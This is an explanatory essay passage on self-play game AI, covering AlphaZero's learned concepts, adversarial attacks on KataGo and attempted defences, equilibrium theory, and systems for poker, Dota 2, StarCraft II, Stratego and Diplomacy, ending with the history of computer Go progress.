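McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. By 128,000 training steps, the weight on each type was close to its value in beginners' books. Piece values mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, described a similar order after studying games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the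 other results. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. Later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's range of first moves in chess narrowed as it trained, whereas the range in recorded human games widened over time. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. Human games went from the equivalent of 1.3 moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven, because the human records come mostly from experts while AlphaZero's include its beginner stage.

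Separate training runs also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly favoured the alternative.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. Some of Stockfish's scores became harder to recover from the network late in training. AlphaZero may have developed better ideas by then, or it may have stored the old ones in a form a linear probe can't detect.

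### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players might not have. They started from the fact that AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to others, and assumed that a concept explains this preference. They represented the concept as a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

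v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step *t*.

Here z⁺ contains the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a worse one. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so the software presumably also requires a minimum difference.)

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then took an earlier version that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A novelty test eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, keeping only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.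 Passing this test suggests that an idea is unusual in human play, though some humans may know it.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each received three or four, with four puzzles per concept. After solving these, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
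|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but two of the next four.

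The evidence that the players learned these particular concepts is weaker than the totals suggest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gain. But the study had no control group, and the first round may just have taught the players to look for strange moves. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists Kramnik as one of the four in its acknowledgements, and he had already studied AlphaZero with McGrath and colleagues. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

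### How human Go changed

Much more evidence comes from professional Go, where players began studying with such programs in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Human moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not found in earlier records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

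*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, reports a similar improvement found by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues write only that the programs "may have" prompted players to explore. The review describes better evidence from a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

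Using a program to judge quality could also overstate how much players' understanding has improved. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have agreed with such programs much more often since 2017. A player who memorises a program's openings will score better by that program's standards, even without understanding them any better, though the openings are probably still good.

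After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. The strongest programs also had gaps in their play, which went unnoticed for several years.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their method resembles AlphaZero's, except that the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When the attacker looks ahead, it also uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming its opponent plays as it does. It can run that network on any position but can't inspect the weights. As the attacker improved, it faced later versions of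 KataGo and then versions that searched more.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a few stray stones were enough to deny KataGo much of its territory, although human players would normally treat such stones as dead. Because this was close to a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while further moves could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

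They trained another attacker against this protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. When the attacker fills the ring's last liberty, it captures the whole ring and usually wins the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

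The attack also works without the protection against early passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, network only | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. The attacker beats KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs.

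Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero when it ran 100,000 simulations per move.

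Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still chose moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Human players have adapted the strategy more successfully, using it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

### Why self-play missed the rings

Unlike an Elo rating, which depends on the opponents a program happens to have met, exploitability measures how much it can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it:

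exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − u*.

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against the program π, and u* is the result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes Black in half the games, u* is 0. A perfect player then has an exploitability of 0, and one that loses every game to some opponent has an exploitability of 1. The attacker's 97.3 per cent win rate at 4,096 simulations means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. By this measure, KataGo is hardly better than a player who moves at random, though it would beat such a player every time.

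Self-play can leave a gap this large because the network learns from the positions that its own games reach. Its average training error is

Σ_s d(s) ℓ(s),

where d(s) is how often self-play reaches position *s* and ℓ(s) is the network's error there. Suppose that one training position in a million contains a ring in danger. AlphaGo Zero's batches of 2,048 positions would then include one only about once every 500 steps, so even a huge error would have little effect on the weights.

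The network's mistake also helps keep these positions rare. The same network plays both sides in self-play, so if it evaluates the ring as safe, it gives little value to moves that attack or defend it. Exploration noise makes the program try some unusual moves, but the attack needs a long series of moves that all look pointless until the end.

In theory, some idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo trains for a limited time with an imperfect network, so the theory doesn't guarantee that KataGo will reach such a strategy.

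### Three attempted defences

Adding rare positions to KataGo's training did not fully fix its weakness to the ring attack, which suggests that their rarity was not the whole problem. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version using just 32 simulations per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring attack.

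Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tested two defences of their own. For the first, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender over nine rounds, with the defender playing 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained the transformer from scratch on its own games and estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 simulations per move.

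All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
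| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then has to take one back. But the rule against repeated positions blocks the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its inputs mark moves that break the rule.

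The arms race shows that rare positions are only part of the explanation. Its defender trained on ring attacks constantly and learned to beat every earlier attacker, but this didn't carry over to rings of a slightly different shape. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Training on examples therefore taught the network to stop particular attacks without teaching it the general principle.

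KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test for whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups. But the transformer had the same weakness, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. To find out which explanation is right, someone would need a comparably strong program that learned without self-play.

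### How serious is the weakness?

More search makes the capture attack harder and require more computation, but it does not remove the weakness. Both tables show that search helps, especially after the arms race, when it cut the separate attacker's win rate from 81 to 4 per cent. But this attacker had trained mostly against defenders that searched less, and the arms race's own final attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. The original KataGo remained vulnerable even at ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

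Such positions hardly ever occur in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. KataGo remains an excellent guide for analysing ordinary games. But the rarity of these positions offers less protection against an opponent who wants to win, because that opponent can steer the game towards a ring.

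The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against an opponent that did not learn, an advantage human players never have over one another. A human champion would probably notice the trick after a few losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs a similar ability by updating them while an attacker is still learning.

They also see some hope in training against many more attacks. Defending against a known attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much in their arms race, so faster ways of finding them would help most. Researchers could also replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly for a strategy nobody can exploit. Several of these methods already exist for games such as poker, StarCraft and Stratego.

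## What happens in games with hidden information, teams or many players?

The methods that might protect KataGo come from research on games in which ordinary self-play can fail completely. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a program always trains to beat its latest version. If that version plays rock, the program learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every new version beats the last, so the program seems to improve steadily, but after three steps it is back where it started.

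The program can avoid this by training against the average of all its past versions, a method from the early 1950s called fictitious play. Suppose it starts with rock and then always picks the best reply to the mix of moves it has played so far, keeping to its previous move if two are equally good. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. The runs get longer, but the total grows faster, so the mix approaches one third each:

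| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.130 |
| 571 | 190 | 210 | 171 | 0.035 |
| 9,481 | 3,160 | 3,240 | 3,081 | 0.008 |

The last column shows points per round for a player who picks moves at random in these proportions. Only the average is safe, because the last 237 moves in this example are all paper, which any opponent would notice. Designers who use fictitious play therefore have to store the past versions or train a network to imitate their average.

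### What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

Playing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

u_i(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ u_i(π_i, π_−i*) for every strategy π_i.

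Here u_i is the average result for player *i*, π_i* is that player's equilibrium strategy, and π_−i* stands for everyone else's.

In a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees me at least the equilibrium result on average, whoever I face. At equilibrium, my opponent can't improve their result by switching strategy, and because their gain is my loss, no switch of theirs can make my result worse. My exploitability is therefore zero.

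The guarantee doesn't mean an equilibrium strategy will win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. It makes a profit only when opponents make mistakes that worsen their own results against it, which poker players do all the time.

The argument fails in other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which isn't zero-sum. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners each choose whether to confess or lie. If both lie, they serve two years each, and if both confess, seven. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other eight. Confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would prefer the outcome where both lie. Adding a third player also removes the guarantee, even if the game is still zero-sum.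 An equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so two players may still gain at the third's expense by changing together.

### Why hidden information is harder

In chess and Go, a player never needs to be unpredictable. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that always picking the move with the highest equilibrium value is enough. This doesn't work in games where players hide information.

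A small poker game shows why. The pot contains one chip. Ann knows whether she has the best hand or the worst, which are equally likely, and she can bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob can call or fold. He should always fold if Ann bets only her best hands, and always call if she bets every hand. At equilibrium, she bets all her best hands and half of her worst ones, so a third of her bets are bluffs, and Bob calls half the time. His calls break even because he wins two chips a third of the time and loses one chip otherwise. Ann's bluffs also break even because she wins the one-chip pot half the time and loses a chip the other half.

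Self-play can cycle through the same strategies here too. If Ann bluffs more, Bob learns to call. She then stops bluffing, so he learns to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

Hidden information also undermines AlphaZero's kind of search. Ann's bluff has no fixed value for a search to find, because its value depends on how often Bob calls, which should depend on how often she bets her other hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the value of a decision depends partly on what players would have done in situations that never came up.

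Poker programs deal with this by considering all the hands a player might hold at once. Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, there are over 10³³ arrangements. (Perolat and colleagues give 10⁶⁶ for each player, but that is roughly the number for both players together.)

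### Regret, modified rewards and populations

Fictitious play is one way to stop the cycling. Another is to minimise regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. For *T* rounds, Perolat and colleagues define it as

R_T = max_a Σ_(t=1..T) (v_t(a) − π_t·v_t),

where v_t(a) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t*, and π_t·v_t is the average earnings of the policy the player used. Suppose you play rock and lose to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is one point better, and scissors would have won, which is two points better. A simple rule called regret matching chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, so you next play paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

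With this rule, total regret grows no faster than the square root of *T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If two players use it in a zero-sum game and each has an average regret of at most 0.01, neither could have gained more than 0.01 per round by playing any fixed strategy against the other's average strategy. Their average strategies are therefore close to an equilibrium.

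Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) extends this to long games by applying regret matching separately in every situation a player can distinguish, such as a particular hand after a particular series of bets. It stores a table entry for each situation. Researchers have used it on games with up to 10¹⁴ situations, but Stratego has far more.

DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, instead changes the rewards during training. Player *i* receives

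r_i − η log(π_i(a_i) / ρ_i(a_i)) + η log(π_j(a_j) / ρ_j(a_j)),

where *j* is the opponent and ρ is a reference policy. A player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than the reference does, and the opponent gets that penalty as a bonus, so the game stays zero-sum. In this modified game, learning settles at a single point instead of circling. That point isn't the equilibrium of the original game, but it becomes the next reference policy, and the procedure repeats.

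Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The example starts with a reference policy of 99.9 per cent heads for both players and sets η to 0.2. After the first stage, the players show heads 89.6 and 26.3 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation gives about 47 and 39 per cent after the second stage, and 48 and 50 per cent after the third. Here the current policy approaches the equilibrium, so there is no need to store or imitate an average policy.

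Designers can also train an agent against a population of opponents. One method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), finds the best mixture of the policies it already has, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock gains paper, then scissors, and the best mixture is then one third of each. This is slow in larger games because, as Perolat and colleagues point out, every new policy needs its own training run and the number required can be enormous.

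### The spinning top

AlphaZero improved without any of these remedies, training only against its latest version. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It describes the strategies in a game as forming a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling at each level as the width. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards perfect play.

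"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the cycles can be extremely long. Its proof for Go uses strategies that treat their first stones as a code. Each player fills half of the board in an order that spells out an identity number, and reads the opponent's number. The two then play to win or lose according to a table they both know. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through every number. With 180 points each, the players can send about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No one would play like this, but the proof shows how many ways there are to beat one opponent without getting better at the game.

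Training against a population of players helps if the population covers the styles of play at its own skill level, because a strategy that beats all of them has to come from a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of several games, each built from about 1,000 players of varying strength. With small populations, training cycled among strategies. Above a critical size, it nearly always reached the best player. In some games that theorists invented to study cycling, no population was large enough.

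The theory also suggests how built-in knowledge and training methods can substitute for each other. A program that is strong at the outset because it uses tree search or has learned from human games starts higher up the spinning top and has fewer cycles to escape. That fits AlphaZero, whose tree search helped it from the first game.

However, Czarnecki and colleagues prove only that the middle is wide. The evidence that the top narrows comes from experiments, mostly with small games and players based on search programs. The ring attack on KataGo is awkward for the theory because it creates a cycle of three that includes one of the strongest Go players in the world: KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

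### What each system was given

The main systems for these games differ in both their training opponents and the help they received from people:

| System | Game | Supplied by people | Training opponents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | A simplified version of the game | Itself, using CFR | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | A simplified version of the game | Copies of itself, using CFR | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
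| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Detailed rewards, some scripted actions | Its latest version (80%), past versions (20%) | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Human games | A league of programs | Ranked above 99.8% of players |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | Filters for obvious mistakes | Itself, with modified rewards | Won 42 of 50 ranked matches |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | No human games | Itself, with gradually smaller updates | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a leading champion |

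Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both poker programs. Each first used a form of CFR to compute a strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes, then searched in more detail during play. Neither learned from human hands. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. AlphaGo Zero similarly found new corner sequences.

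Pluribus is more surprising because no theorem guarantees that its method will work with six players. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm judged it by its results against professionals rather than by its distance from an equilibrium. Poker is probably an easy case because players have few ways to help one another, the rules forbid secret cooperation, and most hands quickly come down to two players.

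### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built a program to play the game. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 in Go, so it is very hard to tell which ones led to the win.

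OpenAI therefore used rewards to give the program a lot of strategic advice. Winning was worth 5 points, but the program also earned 2.25 points for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point when its hero died. Team members who knew the game chose these numbers at the start of the project and changed them little. The team also wrote fixed rules for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve, and restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

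A separate copy of the same network controlled each hero. To make them cooperate, OpenAI mixed individual and shared rewards:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Here ρ_i is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. With τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and with τ = 1, all five receive the average. Low values worked better at first because they made it easier to link a hero's reward to its own actions. OpenAI later raised τ so that the heroes would play for the team.

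Berner and colleagues had the program play a fifth of its games against its past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program gets good at beating its latest version but loses the ability to play against other opponents. Playing against past versions is a rough form of fictitious play, without the averaging or the guarantee of convergence.

By 2018 the program was playing 180 years of Dota a day on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, according to OpenAI. It lost two games against professional teams at that year's world championship, The International. OpenAI then kept training the program until it had played about 45,000 years in total, and attributes its later success to using eight times as much training compute. On 13 April 2019, the program beat OG, the world champions, in both games of their match.

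OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but nearly half of those wins came when the human team abandoned the game. It won 99.0 per cent of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. This was a better test of its weaknesses than the match against OG, although the set of heroes was still limited.

The rewards were useful but perhaps not essential. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The program learned far more slowly, but it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. They didn't find out whether it could have reached professional level this way.

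AlphaStar had a different kind of help, which came from records of human games. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies on a map they can see only partly, and some armies counter others as paper beats rock. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind describe how AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. It then trained in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. Human games still influenced its choice of strategy at this stage. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five had hard-coded rules for some decisions that AlphaStar learned with the help of statistics from human games.

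In the spinning-top picture, the human games started AlphaStar at a high level of skill, and the exploiter agents covered the range of styles near that level. Both programs were major achievements, but neither learned from the rules alone.

### Stratego without human games

DeepNash, which plays Stratego, came closer to learning from the rules alone. It used no human games and no search, and it learned both how to arrange its pieces and how to move them. In April 2022, it won 84 per cent of its 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest Stratego website, and placed third in the site's all-time ranking.

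It also learned to bluff. In one game, it chased an opponent's high-ranking piece with a scout, a weak piece, as if the scout were the strongest piece on the board. The opponent sent a spy to capture the scout and lost the spy. Nobody had programmed the system to bluff. The behaviour follows from the need to be unpredictable.

People contributed to DeepNash in other ways. Perolat and colleagues added rules that removed very unlikely moves and clear mistakes. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and three-time world champion, helped improve the program by looking for weaknesses in successive versions. DeepNash was not yet the best player.

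Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues at several American universities, provided much stronger evidence three years later. It played Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks, knowing that the program would not adapt to him, and won only once.

Sokota and colleagues trained it for a week on 16 graphics processors and trained a second network for four days on four processors, at a total cost of a few thousand dollars. They estimate that the main training run cost about one five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's and used a thirtieth as many games. They credit a better training schedule, which starts with large changes to the policy and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both. Without this balance, learning either remained too cautious or settled on a predictable style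 too early.

Ataraxos also searches, which DeepNash did not. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from these predictions, plays each candidate move forward up to 40 moves, and uses the average results to adjust its move probabilities. It then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. In the match, this took an average of about 1.3 seconds per move.

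Ataraxos's margin over Niemeijer is convincing evidence of superhuman play. It is weaker evidence that Ataraxos is close to an equilibrium, because one person playing 20 games can't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as the attackers that trained against KataGo.

Another recent result suggests that real-time games don't always require detailed rewards. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, though Generals.io is a much simpler game than Dota 2. The program played best when it used a running average of its recent network weights, and Sokota and colleagues saw a similar benefit. Averaging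 weights resembles fictitious play, but fictitious play averages strategies, so its theory doesn't directly apply.

### Diplomacy and the problem of cooperation

All the games above except six-player poker have two sides with opposite interests. Dota 2 involves cooperation, but OpenAI Five's teammates were copies of itself. Copies learn the same habits, so they can coordinate without adapting to unfamiliar teammates.

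Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. Sokota and colleagues report record scores with Ataraxos's methods. But researchers usually test Hanabi programs in teams of identical copies, which can develop a private code for their hints. A person who doesn't know the code would be a poor partner for these programs, even if they score highly with one another.

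Diplomacy combines cooperation with conflict. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended area usually needs support from another unit, often a neighbouring player's. In the standard game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

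*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, comes close to a controlled test of the equilibrium guarantee. They trained DORA, a program that used no human data, to play versions of Diplomacy without negotiation. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, it did well among copies of itself but badly among programs that had learned from human games. The basic rules and the learning method were much the same in both versions, so the most likely reason for the different results is the number of players and the cooperation that comes with it.

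A cooperative game can have several incompatible equilibria. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, because nobody gains by switching alone, but a driver who follows one convention among people who follow the other will crash. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Any equilibrium strategy for one player gets the same result against any equilibrium strategy for the other, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. It matters a great deal in Diplomacy, where DORA's attack fails if it relies on support that human-like players would not give. More self-play wouldn't help, since the rules don't specify which conventions people follow.

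The same research group then used human games as an anchor. Their program Diplodocus (2022) learned from self-play but chose policies π that maximise

Σ_a Q(a) π(a) − λ · KL(π, h),

where *h* is a policy that imitates people and the KL term penalises departures from it. This resembles DeepNash's penalty, except that DeepNash replaces its reference policy as it learns, while Diplodocus stays tied to human play. In a tournament of 200 games without negotiation, with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third in an Elo-style ranking.

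Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game with negotiation by combining a related planning method with a language model trained on messages from over 40,000 human games. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game. Cicero also needed human data to learn to negotiate in English, because two programs training through self-play could invent a language that people don't understand.

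## Was the leap in Go faster than the trend?

AlphaGo's victories surprised many people, but that alone doesn't show that computer Go had departed from its trend. They might never have looked at the trend, or might have expected it to slow down. Checking this requires a record of how well Go programs played before AlphaGo, on a scale that covers both beginners and champions.

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs then move up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A difference of one amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets at the start, so a program can be rated from handicap games against much stronger people. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the leading program, won two of three games against trainee professionals who each gave it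 11 stones. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts the trainees as amateur 6-dans, which would put Handtalk eleven ranks lower, at 6 kyu.

### The record before AlphaGo

| Date | Program | Strength or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Best programs | 20 kyu at most |
| 1997 | Handtalk | About 6 kyu |
| 2009 | Early MCTS programs | Low amateur dan ranks on the KGS server |
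| 2011 | Zen | 5 dan on KGS |
| 2012 | Zen | Beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 with no handicap |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | Briefly 7 dan on KGS |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
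| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The early entries are unreliable, because programs rarely played in human tournaments and people who knew a program's weaknesses did much better against it. In 1998, strong players could still beat programs after giving them a handicap of 25 stones or more. But the long-term rate is fairly clear. Programs rose from 20 kyu in 1983 to 5 dan in 2011, a gain of 24 ranks in 28 years.

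Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reached nearly the same figure from several sets of data, about one stone per year for three decades. Progress was uneven. In the Ing Challenge, one of the sources, the winner of an annual computer tournament played young human players for prize money. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but didn't fall at all during one three-year period.

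Grace also estimated that roughly half of this progress came from faster computers and the rest from better software. She based this on how much Go programs gained from extra computing power. Around the middle of the range, a program with twice the computing power beat the original about 65 per cent of the time, a gain of about 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less.

After 2011, the best programs' ranks on KGS rose more slowly. Neural networks then began to help, before DeepMind had announced AlphaGo. Facebook's darkforest programs gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute published on the eve of the Lee Sedol match. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had also added neural networks.

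### What experts predicted

After the Fan Hui match, people at DeepMind and elsewhere pointed out that experts had expected such a result to take another decade or more. Those experts included Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and named Monte Carlo tree search.

Brundage found that opinion was more divided than the pessimistic quotations suggest. In early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. At about the same time, specialists at a game-AI gathering generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so the pessimistic quotations may not have been typical.

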